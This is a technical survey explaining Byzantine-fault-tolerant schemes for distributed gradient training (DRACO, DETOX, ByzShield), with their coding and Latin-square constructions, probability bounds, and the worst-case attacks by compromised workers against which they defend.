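To withstand two attackers, the server forms three groups of five, and each worker does five times as much work as in ordinary training. Withstanding seven attackers, the largest possible minority, takes all 15 workers in a single group, each computing the whole batch, so the cluster is no faster than one of its machines. Blanchard and colleagues had this situation in mind when they rejected replication. With groups, it already happens with four attackers, because they require groups of nine and 15 workers aren't enough for two such groups.

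Traffic from the workers doesn't grow with q, since each of them still sends a single vector.

With more than q attackers, the guarantee can fail completely. If 15 workers are split into three groups of r = 5, three colluding attackers in the same group control the outcome of its vote. The server adds the winning gradients, so if the attackers know the other groups' gradients, they can give the total any value, just as a single attacker can with a plain average. But six attackers do no harm if each group contains two of them.

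### The cyclic code

DRACO has a second version, the cyclic code, in which the workers' assignments overlap. The server arranges the K parts of the batch in a circle and gives each worker 2q + 1 consecutive parts, starting one place further along for each worker. For six workers and one attacker, the matrix becomes:

```
1 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
1 0 0 0 1 1
1 1 0 0 0 1
```

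Every part still has 2q + 1 copies, but the number of workers no longer needs to be a multiple of 2q + 1. With 15 workers and four attackers, each worker computes nine of the 15 parts, or 60% of the batch. Under the group assignment, every worker would compute the whole batch.

If each worker sent its 2q + 1 gradients separately, the server could take a vote on each part, but the traffic would be 2q + 1 times as large. In the cyclic code, each worker sends one weighted sum of its gradients, using different weights from the other workers. No two honest workers send the same vector, so the server can't look for matching vectors.

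A small example from Chen and colleagues shows how it can still find the total. Four workers share four parts with gradients g₁ to g₄. Each worker has three of the parts, and one worker is an attacker. The three honest workers send:

- g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃
- −g₂ − 2g₃ + g₄
- g₁ − g₃ + 2g₄

Any two of these vectors are enough to compute the total G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄. Adding the first and second gives G, as does subtracting the second from the third or averaging the first and third. The fourth worker should send a vector with the same property, such as 2g₁ + g₂ + 3g₄, but it adds an error e. The server computes the total from each of the six possible pairs. The three pairs of honest workers all give G, while the pairs that include the attacker give G + e/3, G + e/2 and G + e. These three values are all different, so each gets one vote and G wins with three.

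A large cluster would have far too many combinations to try. DRACO therefore chooses weights that let the server locate the attackers directly with a Fourier transform.

For each coordinate of the gradient, the workers send a list of K numbers, one from each worker. A Fourier transform splits this list into waves of K frequencies. With DRACO's weights, 2q of these frequencies are missing if all workers are honest, whatever the gradients are. An attacker's error is a spike at one position in the list, and a spike contains every frequency, so anything the server finds in those 2q frequencies must come from the attackers. Each attacker contributes two unknowns, its position and the size of its error, so 2q measurements are enough to locate q attackers. The server then discards their vectors and combines the remaining ones into the total, as it could with any honest pair in the small example.

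Repeating this search for every coordinate would be slow, so the server first reduces each worker's vector to one number, a randomly weighted sum of its entries. An error goes unnoticed only if its weighted entries cancel out, which has probability zero if the attackers can't predict the weights. The server's total work grows in proportion to Kd, as it does for the vote.

The workers use complex numbers as weights, and sending both a real and an imaginary part would double the size of every message. Chen and colleagues avoid this by putting half of the gradient's entries in the real parts and the other half in the imaginary parts.

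With a majority vote, the server gets the correct gradient first and then identifies the attackers as the workers who disagreed with it. With the cyclic code, the server must locate the attackers before it can compute the total. The cyclic code also depends more heavily on accurate arithmetic. Honest workers can return identical gradients for the same file, down to the last bit, but the cyclic code has each worker send a different weighted sum, so the server can't check whether they match. Rounding also leaves small values in the frequencies that should be empty. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so in practice the server needs a threshold to separate rounding errors from attacks.

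### Experiments on 45 workers

Chen and colleagues tested both versions in 2018 on Amazon's cloud, with 45 workers and one server. They used three data sets: MNIST, with 70,000 images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small colour images in ten classes; and 10,662 movie reviews. The models ranged from a text classifier with 154,000 parameters to ResNet-18 with 11 million. At each of 10,000 steps, one, three or five randomly chosen workers sent either the reversed gradient, with c = 100, or a constant vector of −100s.

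With plain averaging, a single attacker could keep training from converging. DRACO converged in every experiment. Chen and colleagues compared it with the geometric median, a robust aggregation rule, which sometimes failed under the constant attack and usually worked, but slowly, under the reversed-gradient attack. The table shows how many times faster DRACO reached a given accuracy than the geometric median under the reversed-gradient attack, with the group version first and the cyclic code second.

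| Attackers | Copies r | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 88% | Movie reviews, 95% | Movie reviews, 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 4.2 / 3.3 | 5.4 / 4.2 | 12 / 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 4.3 / 3.4 | 6.4 / 4.5 | 19 / 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 7.5 / 4.7 | 19 / 12 |

On CIFAR-10, DRACO also reached 90%, which the geometric median never did. The cyclic code was slower than the group version throughout. (Chen and colleagues call these figures test accuracies, but 98.5% on unseen movie reviews would be remarkable for such a small network, so those for the reviews may come from the training data.)

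DRACO's lead over the geometric median is larger with five attackers than with one, although its workers then have to compute 11 copies of everything instead of three. The reason is that the workers compute these copies in parallel, while the geometric median is a long calculation on the server, during which all the workers wait. Chen and colleagues measured the time per step for three larger image classifiers, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and AlexNet, and divided it into computing gradients, communicating, encoding and decoding. With five attackers and a batch of 180 pictures, a DRACO worker had to process about 44 pictures per step instead of four, but the geometric median took so long to calculate that DRACO was several times faster overall. DRACO was still slow compared with ordinary SGD, since its encoding and decoding alone could take several times as long as ordinary SGD needs to compute its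 gradients.

So the speed-ups depend heavily on which method DRACO is compared with. The geometric median is slow to compute, and these experiments don't include faster rules such as the coordinate-wise median. The crudeness of the attacks matters less, at least for DRACO, because its guarantee covers every possible error. Chen and colleagues tested no more than 11% attackers. Tolerating 20 attackers among the 45 workers would require 41 copies of each file. The 45 workers can form equal groups of three, but not of seven or 11, and the paper doesn't explain how the group version handled this.

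*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a competing system, reports much less favourable results for DRACO. The test trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers, none of which attacked. It used the group version of DRACO, which had performed better than the cyclic code. DRACO's final accuracy matched that of the other systems, but its throughput was at least ten times lower. Multi-Krum took only 19% longer than ordinary training to reach half of the final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43% longer.

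Damaskinos and colleagues attribute DRACO's slower training mainly to the 2q + 1 copies. The copies can't fully explain the low throughput, because throughput hardly changed when the researchers raised q from one to four, which triples the copies from three to nine. DRACO ran on PyTorch while the other systems ran on TensorFlow, which may account for part of the gap. The researchers do credit DRACO with needing only 2q + 1 workers in total, compared with 4q + 3 for Bulyan. With 19 workers, Bulyan can withstand four attackers and DRACO nine, although with nine attackers every DRACO worker would have to compute the whole batch.

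### When attackers are a fixed share of the workers

The more serious objection to DRACO concerns large clusters. If each worker computes a fraction (2q + 1)/K of the batch, the cluster can compute gradients at most K/(2q + 1) times as fast as a single worker. Suppose that a fixed share α of the workers are attackers, so that q = αK. Then

K / (2αK + 1) < 1/(2α)

however many workers there are. If 10% are attackers, a cluster of 1,000 workers is less than five times as fast as one worker, and adding another 1,000 makes almost no difference. In *DETOX*, Rajput and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DRACO, called this overhead "prohibitive" when there are many attackers.

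Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection and conceded that median-based rules can tolerate a roughly constant fraction of attackers, at least in the average case, while DRACO may tolerate far fewer. But they considered it realistic to assume that the number of malicious workers stays constant as the cluster grows. Then r stays constant too, and adding workers speeds up training as usual. With three attackers, for example, 700 workers form 100 groups of seven.

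Whether this assumption is realistic depends on what causes the false gradients. It seems reasonable if an intruder has captured a handful of machines, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in software that all the machines run could capture a large share of them. Hardware faults become more frequent in proportion to the number of machines, but they occur more or less at random and seldom affect most of a group at once, so they don't require protection against the worst possible set of q workers.

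Researchers still use DRACO as a benchmark for newer schemes. In a comparison published by Li and colleagues in March 2026, DRACO learned best, but each worker had to compute 41 gradients per step to tolerate 20 attackers. Their own method also assigns files cyclically, but each worker sends a plain average of its gradients and the server applies a robust aggregation rule. It came close to DRACO's result with about half the computation, but it does not recover the exact gradient.

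Chen and colleagues suggested recovering the gradient only approximately, since slightly inexact updates often do no noticeable harm. They asked whether such a scheme could tolerate more bad workers or need less computation. Rajput and colleagues pursued this idea a year later, using groups with far fewer than 2q + 1 members.

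## Groups with fewer copies: random and chosen attackers

DETOX uses the same kind of groups as DRACO but makes them much smaller, often only three workers each. Attackers can then outvote the honest workers in some groups, so the server no longer recovers the exact gradient. Rajput and colleagues accept this to avoid the heavy computation of exact recovery, which *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) still describes as a significant burden on the workers. The vote only has to filter out most of the false gradients, because the server then applies a robust aggregation rule to the gradients that win the votes.

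How much corruption the vote filters out depends on how the attackers are spread across the groups. With groups of three, five attackers do no harm if each is in a different group, but any two in the same group win its vote.

### Attackers in random groups

The DETOX server divides the K workers into K/r groups at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A group can have any of C(K, r) sets of members, all equally likely, and C(q, i) · C(K − q, r − i) of these sets contain exactly i attackers. Attackers control the vote if i is at least r′, which has probability

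P = [Σ C(q, i) · C(K − q, r − i)] / C(K, r), with the sum running from i = r′ to r

This is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. In their main experiments, Rajput and colleagues used 45 workers, five attackers and r = 3. Of the 14,190 possible sets of three workers, 400 contain two attackers and 10 contain three, so

P = 410 / 14,190 ≈ 2.9%

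The average number of false votes is the sum of the 15 groups' probabilities, 15P ≈ 0.43, even though the groups are not independent. The attackers therefore distort 2.9% of the files on average, compared with 5/45, or 11.1%, without replication. Across all the ways five attackers can fall into the 15 groups, they have a 60% chance of winning no vote, a 37% chance of winning one and a 3% chance of winning two.

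In a very large cluster, removing one attacker hardly changes the share of attackers among the remaining workers, so for r = 3, P is close to 3α² − 2α³, where α = q/K. This is von Neumann's formula for three machines that fail independently. For 45 workers it gives 3.4%, which is slightly too high.

In these experiments, grouping doesn't reduce the effective batch size, which was a concern of one reviewer of the paper by Rajput and colleagues. The reviewer reasoned that 45 workers in groups of three process only 15 different files, but each worker computes gradients for 96 samples instead of 32. The batch still has 1,440 samples, though the workers do three times as much computation.

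The next table applies the formula to larger groups, again with 45 workers and five attackers. Its last column gives the result for attackers who choose their groups.

| Copies r | Groups | False votes, average | Files distorted, average | Files distorted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.43 | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.65% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.01% | 20% |
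| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The theorem and its conditions

Rajput and colleagues proved that the average number of false votes falls exponentially as r grows. The published version of the paper by Rajput and colleagues requires only that the attackers' share α be below some unspecified constant, but the appendix of the longer version gives numbers. If r is at least 5, K is at least 2r and α is below 1/40, then

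average number of false votes ≤ (2q/r) · [40α(1 − α)]^((r−1)/2)

The condition α < 1/40 makes the expression in square brackets less than 1, and adding two copies multiplies the bound by at most that expression. The proof replaces the sum in the hypergeometric formula with its largest term times the number of terms, then simplifies the binomial coefficients. The number 40 comes from the case r = 5, where the proof gives 16√6, or about 39.2. A smaller number would be enough for larger r.

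A corollary shows how many copies are enough to leave only a few false votes. If α is at most 1/80, the expression in square brackets is less than 1/2, so two extra copies at least halve the bound. Since the bound is at most 2q · (1/2)^((r−1)/2), it takes 1 + log₂(q) halvings to bring it down to 1. This gives the condition

r ≥ 3 + 2 log₂(q)

With this many copies, the number of false votes is at most 1 + 2 log₂(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ below 1/2. For example, there are at most 14 false votes with probability at least 99%, however many attackers there are. The proof uses the fact that a group with an attacker majority uses up more attackers than honest workers, which makes an attacker majority in any other group less likely. A large number of false votes is therefore rarer than it would be if the groups were independent.

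The slow growth of r addresses the main objection to DRACO. With 8,500 workers, 100 of them attackers, DRACO needs 201 copies of each file, so the cluster computes gradients at most 42 times as fast as one worker. The corollary requires 17 copies, which allows 500 groups and a speed-up of 500. The reduction in copies is small when there are only a few attackers. With five, the corollary requires nine copies and DRACO requires 11.

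However, the corollary gives a weak guarantee. The 14 false votes it allows in the cluster of 8,500 would be 2.8% of the 500 groups, while the attackers are only 1.2% of the workers. By the hypergeometric formula, the average is far lower, at less than one false vote in a billion steps if the server draws new groups each time. The theorem's bound is an average of 0.026 false votes per step with 17 copies, but by the exact formula five copies are enough to achieve that. Rajput and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constants, so calculating P directly is a better way to choose r for a real cluster.

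The limits of 1/40 and 1/80 also come from the method of proof. Chernoff's bound gives P ≤ [4α(1 − α)]^(r/2) for any α below 1/2, so the chance of a false vote falls exponentially with r for any minority of attackers, though slowly if the minority is large. With 30% attackers, two extra copies reduce this bound by only 16%.

The theorem does not cover the experiments. With 45 workers, a share below 1/40 means at most one attacker, who could not win a vote. The experiments had 11% attackers, which is above that limit, and used r = 3, which the theorem also excludes. A separate lemma for r = 3 limits the average number of false votes to q(4α − 2α²)/3, without a condition on α. For the experiments, this bound is 0.70, and the exact average is 0.43. Rajput and colleagues also simulated 220,000 workers in groups of 11, with 19,958 attackers (9%). The exact formula gives an average of only about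 3.4 false votes among the 20,000 groups, although the share of attackers is more than three times the theorem's limit.

### Attackers who choose their groups

An adversary who knows the groups can do much better than the average. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe the best attack, which is to put exactly r′ attackers in each of as many groups as possible. With q attackers, that is ⌊q/r′⌋ groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each group has a fraction r/K of the batch, so the distortion fraction is

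⌊q/r′⌋ · r/K

With groups of three, five chosen attackers can win two votes. They then distort 2 of the 15 files, or 13.3%, which is more than the 11.1% they could distort without replication. Random attackers distort only 2.9% on average, so replication helps against them, but chosen attackers can distort more than four times as much and make it a disadvantage. The gap is much wider with nine copies. Random attackers almost never win a vote, but five chosen ones can always take over one of the five groups and distort a fifth of the batch.

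When r′ divides q, the formula gives (q/K) · 2r/(r+1), the most that q attackers can distort under any assignment with r copies. Groups reach this limit because each worker has only one file, so an attacker who helps win one vote wastes no copies on votes that the attackers lose.

Konstantinidis and colleagues calculated the distortion for the most and least harmful choices of attackers among 15 workers in groups of three. The least harmful choice spreads the attackers evenly over the groups. The table also includes the average distortion for randomly chosen attackers, calculated with the hypergeometric formula.

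| Attackers | No replication | Groups, least harmful | Groups, random average | Groups, most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0 | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 27% | 0 | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 0 | 24% | 40% |
| 6 | 40% | 20% | 34% | 60% |
| 7 | 47% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

With two random attackers, voting reduces the distortion from 13% to 3%, but with seven it barely reduces it. When the attackers are chosen to do the most harm, voting is never better than no replication. Six attackers chosen this way control three of the five groups, so taking the median of the five winning gradients fails too, although a median of the 15 workers' own gradients would still have an honest majority.

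Groups have the same weakness when workers are merely slow. *Probabilistic Gradient Coding via Structure-Preserving Sparsification* (2026) reports that groups have a low average error but a high error when an adversary chooses which workers don't respond. If s workers are missing, the worst-case error is ⌊s/r⌋ · r/K. The formula uses r instead of r′ because only one copy needs to arrive.

### What the random assumption requires

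Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy say that DETOX relies on attackers being chosen at random at each step. In the model of Rajput and colleagues, however, the attackers can be any fixed set of q workers, and the server draws the groups at random. The calculation is valid as long as the choice of attackers doesn't depend on that draw.

Hardware faults usually meet this condition, even if they are not random themselves. Suppose five machines in the same rack fail together because of a bad power supply. If the server had formed groups from neighbouring machines, these five could easily make up the majority in one or two groups. After a random draw, they are no more likely to share a group than any other five machines. Another reviewer of the DETOX paper asked whether power outages and communication failures should be modelled as worst-case attacks. The random average is more realistic for such failures.

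An intruder meets the condition only by choosing machines before the draw or without knowing its result. DETOX draws the groups once and keeps them for the whole run, so an intruder who can move between machines has time to find them. The intruder can tell that two captured workers are in the same group because they receive the same file. An intruder who controls five of the 45 workers and moves to five others at random has a 40% chance at each step of holding two from the same group. By keeping such a pair and moving the other three, the intruder reaches the worst case of two false votes after about nine steps on average, out of the thousands that training takes. Rajput and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the attackers never change.

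Even with fixed attackers, the single draw has a drawback, because the average of 0.43 false votes per step is spread unevenly across runs. About 60% of runs can have none at any step, 37% can have one at every step, and 3% can have two at every step. The server draws a new batch at each step, so an unlucky run doesn't permanently lose any particular part of the data. But some of its gradients are false at every step, and the server can't detect this from the vote.

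### Would new groups at each step help?

The server could instead draw new groups in secret at each step. This would add little work, since the server has to send out new files anyway. An intruder could no longer use what the captured machines learned in the previous step to decide which machines to capture next.

But secrecy doesn't stop the attackers from using the groups they happen to be in, because colluding workers can compare their files before they answer. If r = 3, two attackers who find they have the same file know they have a majority and can both return the same false gradient. Attackers who are alone in their groups lose nothing by returning the true gradient. The average therefore remains 0.43 false votes per step. The server could prevent the comparison only by stopping the attackers from communicating, which it can't do if they control their machines.

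Drawing new groups at each step also spreads the risk over all runs, which can make matters worse. With 15 workers and six attackers, 270 of the 5,005 possible sets of attackers control three of the five groups. If the server keeps its groups, the attackers have a majority of the winning gradients at every step in about 5% of runs, and never in the rest. If it draws new groups at each step, they have a majority in about one step out of 19 in every run. At those steps they can make a median equal any vector they like, and a single huge update may be enough to ruin the model. Unless the server limits the size of its updates, keeping the groups would be safer in this case.

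The strongest reason to draw new groups is that the server can then identify attackers by recording which workers disagree. In a fixed group with two colluding attackers, the honest third worker loses every vote and looks like the faulty one. If the groups change, the attackers outvote different honest workers. Honest workers always agree, so an honest worker can disagree with at most q others. Suppose 45 workers are in groups of three, and the same five attackers lie whenever they have a majority. Each attacker would exceed that limit after about 38 steps on average. Konstantinidis and colleagues reassign workers at each step for this reason, though they use a different assignment. DETOX only votes, so changing its groups would not help its server identify attackers.

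Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, also use randomness to expose attackers over time. Their server checks the gradients at randomly chosen steps and permanently removes any worker it catches, so repeated random draws favour the server. If it checks 10% of steps and an attacker lies independently in half of all steps, the attacker has at most a 0.6% chance of escaping detection for 100 steps. In DETOX, by contrast, an attacker who wins a vote can try again at the next step, with or without new groups.

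Records and random checks of this kind depend on the attackers staying the same. An adversary who sees each new grouping before choosing which workers to corrupt can cause the worst case at every step, because five attackers can win two votes however the 45 workers are divided into groups of three.

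## Spreading files so that attackers share few of them

When each worker has only one file, attackers who know the groups can make every corrupted copy count toward a majority. ByzShield, which Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy designed to withstand such attackers, gives each worker several smaller files, and no two workers share more than one. With three copies of each file, two attackers can then distort at most one small file, because their corrupted copies of the others are outvoted.

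Spreading the files takes no extra computation. With 15 workers and r = 3, a worker in a group has one file containing a fifth of the batch, while a ByzShield worker has five files, each containing a twenty-fifth. Both compute gradients for a fifth of the batch, but the ByzShield worker returns five vectors instead of one.

### Building the assignment from Latin squares

A Latin square of order l is an l × l grid filled with l symbols, with each symbol appearing exactly once in every row and column. A completed sudoku, for example, is a Latin square of order 9. Two Latin squares of the same order are orthogonal if, when one is laid over the other, every ordered pair of symbols occurs in exactly one cell. ByzShield uses r Latin squares of order l, each orthogonal to all the others. The cluster has K = rl workers and f = l² files, and each worker processes l files.

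Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy illustrate this with l = 5 and r = 3. They number rows and columns from 0 and put the remainder of αi + j after division by 5 in row i and column j, with α = 1, 2 and 3 for the squares L1, L2 and L3. The grid below shows the three squares laid over one another. The first digit in each cell is its symbol in L1, the second its symbol in L2 and the third its symbol in L3:

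```
000  111  222  333  444
123  234  340  401  012
241  302  413  024  130
314  420  031  142  203
432  043  104  210  321
```

To check that L1 and L2 are orthogonal, suppose a cell contains s in L1 and t in L2. Then s = i + j and t = 2i + j, so the row is i = t − s and the column is j = s − i, and only one cell contains that pair. For L1 and L3 the difference is 2i, which also determines i because 2 has an inverse modulo 5. The same formula works whenever l is prime, and with finite-field arithmetic it also works for prime powers such as 4, 8 and 9. It produces l − 1 squares, and no order l allows more, so Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy require r ≤ l − 1.

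The server now splits the batch into 25 files and arranges them in a grid of the same size:

```
 0  1  2  3  4
 5  6  7  8  9
10 11 12 13 14
15 16 17 18 19
20 21 22 23 24
```

Each worker stands for one symbol in one square and receives the files in the cells where that symbol appears. Workers U0 to U4 stand for the symbols 0 to 4 in L1, U5 to U9 for those in L2, and U10 to U14 for those in L3.

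| Symbol | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | U0: 0, 9, 13, 17, 21 | U5: 0, 8, 11, 19, 22 | U10: 0, 7, 14, 16, 23 |
| 1 | U1: 1, 5, 14, 18, 22 | U6: 1, 9, 12, 15, 23 | U11: 1, 8, 10, 17, 24 |
| 2 | U2: 2, 6, 10, 19, 23 | U7: 2, 5, 13, 16, 24 | U12: 2, 9, 11, 18, 20 |
| 3 | U3: 3, 7, 11, 15, 24 | U8: 3, 6, 14, 17, 20 | U13: 3, 5, 12, 19, 21 |
| 4 | U4: 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | U9: 4, 7, 10, 18, 21 | U14: 4, 6, 13, 15, 22 |

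Each cell holds only one symbol from a given square, so the five workers from one square share no files, and together they hold the whole batch once. Two workers from different squares share exactly one file, because their pair of symbols occurs in exactly one cell. In effect, the server makes three copies of the batch and divides each into five portions in a different way. A group assignment also divides three copies into five portions, but it divides them all in the same way, so each worker shares all its files with two others and none with the rest.

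### What three attackers can do

Suppose the attackers are U0, U5 and U11. U0 and U5 share file 0, U0 and U11 share file 17, and U5 and U11 share file 8. Two matching copies win a vote, so these attackers can distort files 0, 8 and 17, which make up 12% of the batch. Under a scheme that assigns workers to groups, three attackers who choose their groups can distort 20%, the same as without replication.

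Some other sets of three attackers distort fewer files. U0, U5 and U10 all hold file 0 and share no other file, so they distort one. U0, U1 and U2 come from the same square and distort none. Among the 455 possible sets of three attackers, 30 distort no file, 25 distort one, 300 distort two and 100 distort three.

With groups, 270 of the 455 possible sets of attackers do no damage, and the other 185 distort one of five large files. The average damage is 8.1% of the batch under both assignments, so ByzShield has no advantage on average when the attackers are random, as with most hardware faults. Groups have a 41% chance of losing a fifth of the batch, while ByzShield has a 93% chance of losing between 4% and 12%. If an adversary can pick the set, only the largest loss matters, which is 20% with groups and 12% with ByzShield.

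### Expansion and the second eigenvalue

Listing every possible set of attackers soon becomes impossible as clusters grow, so Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also derive a limit from graph theory. They represent the assignment as a bipartite graph, with workers on one side, files on the other and an edge from each worker to each of its files. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) uses the same kind of graph for a scheme in which the server also computes some results.

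A graph has good expansion if every small set of workers is connected to many different files. This limits the damage because, by the sharper counting limit, q attackers who hold N different files can distort at most (ql − N)/(r′ − 1) of them, a limit that falls as N grows. To use it, we still need a lower bound on N that holds whichever workers the adversary picks.

Let aⱼ be the number of attackers who hold file j. These numbers add up to ql, and only N of them are not zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

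(ql)² ≤ N · Σ aⱼ²

so N must be large if the sum of squares is small. That sum counts, for every ordered pair of attackers, the files they share, with each attacker also paired with itself. It is small when attackers have few files in common.

An eigenvalue bounds the sum for every set of attackers. A random walk starts at a worker, picks one of its l files at random and then moves to a random one of the r workers that hold this file, possibly the same worker. The probability of moving from one worker to another is the number of files they share divided by lr. These probabilities form a K × K matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1. The larger its second-largest eigenvalue, μ₁, the more slowly the walk's position becomes independent of where it started. In a group assignment the walk never leaves its starting group, so μ₁ = 1, the worst possible value.

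In ByzShield the walk stays where it is with probability 1/r and otherwise moves to a random worker from another square. Suppose a vector has one entry per worker, and its entries add up to zero within each square. When the matrix multiplies this vector, the contributions from other squares cancel, leaving the original vector divided by r, so 1/r is an eigenvalue. The only other eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so μ₁ = 1/r.

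To apply this to q attackers, write a vector with a 1 for each attacker and a 0 for each honest worker. Split it into a constant part, with squared length q²/K, and a remainder, with squared length q − q²/K. The matrix leaves the constant part unchanged and contributes at most μ₁ times the remainder's squared length, which gives

Σ aⱼ² ≤ lr · [q²/K + μ₁(q − q²/K)]

Combining the two inequalities gives the smallest number of files that q attackers can hold, which Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy call β and obtain from a lemma by Zhu and Chugg:

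N ≥ β = (ql/r) / [μ₁ + (1 − μ₁)q/K]

They then insert β into the counting limit to get

distorted files ≤ γ = (ql − β) / (r′ − 1)

For q = 3 in the example, ql/r is 5 and the expression in square brackets is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/5) = 7/15. This gives β ≈ 10.71 and γ ≈ 15 − 10.71 = 4.29, so three attackers can distort at most four files.

The true maximum is three. The limit is loose because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact only if each of the N files is held by the same number of attackers. Here that number would be 1.4, which is impossible because it must be whole. U0, U5 and U11 actually hold 12 different files, and with N = 12 the counting limit gives 15 − 12 = 3.

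### The worst case for each number of attackers

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found the true worst cases by trying every possible set of attackers. For 15 workers, the table compares these with the limit γ and with the worst cases for groups of three and for no replication.

| Attackers | Limit γ | ByzShield, files out of 25 | ByzShield | Groups | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.11 | 1 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
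| 3 | 4.29 | 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.96 | 5 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 10.00 | 8 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 13.33 | 12 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 16.90 | 14 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

ByzShield has lower distortion than groups in every row. The reduction averages 36%, which matches the figure in the paper's abstract, but it ranges from 80% with two attackers to 7% with seven. With six or more attackers, ByzShield does worse than no replication. With seven, attackers control 14 of the 25 votes, so a median of the winning gradients would have no honest majority, even though eight of the 15 workers are honest.

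With fewer than r′ attackers, every vote is safe. (The paper says in one place that recovery is also perfect with exactly r′, but its own Claim 2 requires fewer. An adversary can always choose r′ workers who hold the same file.)

In a later paper, *Aspis*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2021) write that no optimal attack on ByzShield is known and that they again had to search all combinations of attackers. This is easy for seven attackers among 15 workers, where there are only 6,435 combinations, but for 20 attackers among 100 workers there are more than 10²⁰. With three copies of each file, however, a simple counting argument explains most of the results.

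Every two attackers from different squares share exactly one file, and attackers from the same square share none. If no file has three attackers, the number of distorted files therefore equals the number of pairs from different squares. The adversary gets the most pairs by spreading the attackers evenly over the squares:

- Two attackers from different squares form one pair.
- Three attackers, one from each square, form three.
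- Four, split 2, 1 and 1, form 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
- Five, split 2, 2 and 1, form 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.
- Six, split 2, 2 and 2, form 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

These are the first five values in the table. Six attackers reach the maximum if they are U0, U1, U7, U9, U10 and U11, because 12 pairs of them each share a different file.

Seven attackers split into groups of 3, 2 and 2 form 16 pairs across groups, but they can distort at most 14 files. Some file is always assigned to three attackers, and it accounts for three of the pairs but counts as only one distorted file.

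They can't avoid this because every file satisfies s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂ modulo 5, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the symbols in the file's cell in L1, L2 and L3. This follows from (i + j) + (3i + j) = 2(2i + j). Suppose three attackers come from L1 and two from each of the other squares. The attackers from L1 and L3 give at least four different sums s₁ + s₃ modulo 5, so the sums miss at most one value. The attackers from L2 give two different values of 2s₂, so at least one of these is among the sums, and the corresponding file has three attackers. Other ways of splitting seven attackers distort no more than 14 files.

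For 21 workers and 49 files, with seven files per worker, the fractions in *Aspis* correspond to 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16, 21, 25 and 29 distorted files for two to ten attackers. Counting pairs explains the values for up to eight attackers. With seven attackers, ByzShield is still slightly better than no replication (32.7% distorted against 33.3%), but with eight it is worse.

Both clusters break even near one third, which also follows from the pairs. Attackers spread over three squares form at most q²/3 pairs from different squares, and there are l² = K²/9 files. The distortion fraction is therefore at most 3(q/K)², which is less than q/K whenever attackers make up less than a third of the workers. The same argument works for any odd r. Attackers from r squares form at most q²(r − 1)/(2r) pairs, and each distorted file uses up at least r′(r′ − 1)/2 of them, so

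distorted files / f ≤ [4r/(r + 1)] · (q/K)²

This is the general limit on voting, (q/K) · 2r/(r + 1), multiplied by 2q/K. It is lower than γ whenever attackers are a minority, so this assignment doesn't need the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue method is useful for graphs in which the number of shared files varies from pair to pair.

Going from three copies to seven raises the new limit slightly, from 3(q/K)² to 3.5(q/K)², but it also raises the number of attackers needed to distort even one file from two to four.

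### Other cluster sizes and Ramanujan graphs

The requirement for r orthogonal squares is stricter than necessary. *Pairs of MOLS of order ten satisfying non-trivial relations* (Gill and Wanless, 2022) uses the fact that k − 2 mutually orthogonal Latin squares are equivalent to a k-net, a structure with k classes of lines. The two additional classes are the rows and the columns, so the server can also assign each row and each column of files to its own worker. Workers for two different rows share no files, while a row's worker shares one file with each column's worker and one with each symbol's worker.

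Three copies therefore require only one Latin square. The server can build one of any order l by putting the remainder of i + j after division by l in row i, column j, so K can be any multiple of three from six upwards. For l = 2, this gives the earlier example with six workers and four files. For the 45 workers in the DETOX experiments, l is 15 and there are 225 files. Five attackers form at most eight pairs from different classes, so they can distort at most eight files, or 3.6% of the batch, compared with 13.3% when workers are in groups of three.

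Storing five copies of each file requires three mutually orthogonal Latin squares besides the rows and columns, and these don't exist for every order. Order 6 doesn't even have an orthogonal pair. Order 10, which would suit a cluster of 50 workers, has pairs, but whether it has a set of three was still an open question when Gill and Wanless worked on it. They found 18,526,320 essentially different pairs with a certain algebraic regularity and showed that none of them extends to a set of three.

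ByzShield's second construction uses Ramanujan graphs. A bipartite graph in which each worker has l files and each file has r workers is a Ramanujan graph if

√(lrμ₁) ≤ √(l − 1) + √(r − 1)

The left-hand side is the second largest singular value of the matrix that records which worker has which file. The right-hand side is a natural target because the second singular value of graphs with fixed l and r can't stay below it by any fixed amount as the graphs grow. For the assignment with 15 workers, the left-hand side is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the right-hand side is about 3.41, so the Latin squares give a Ramanujan graph.

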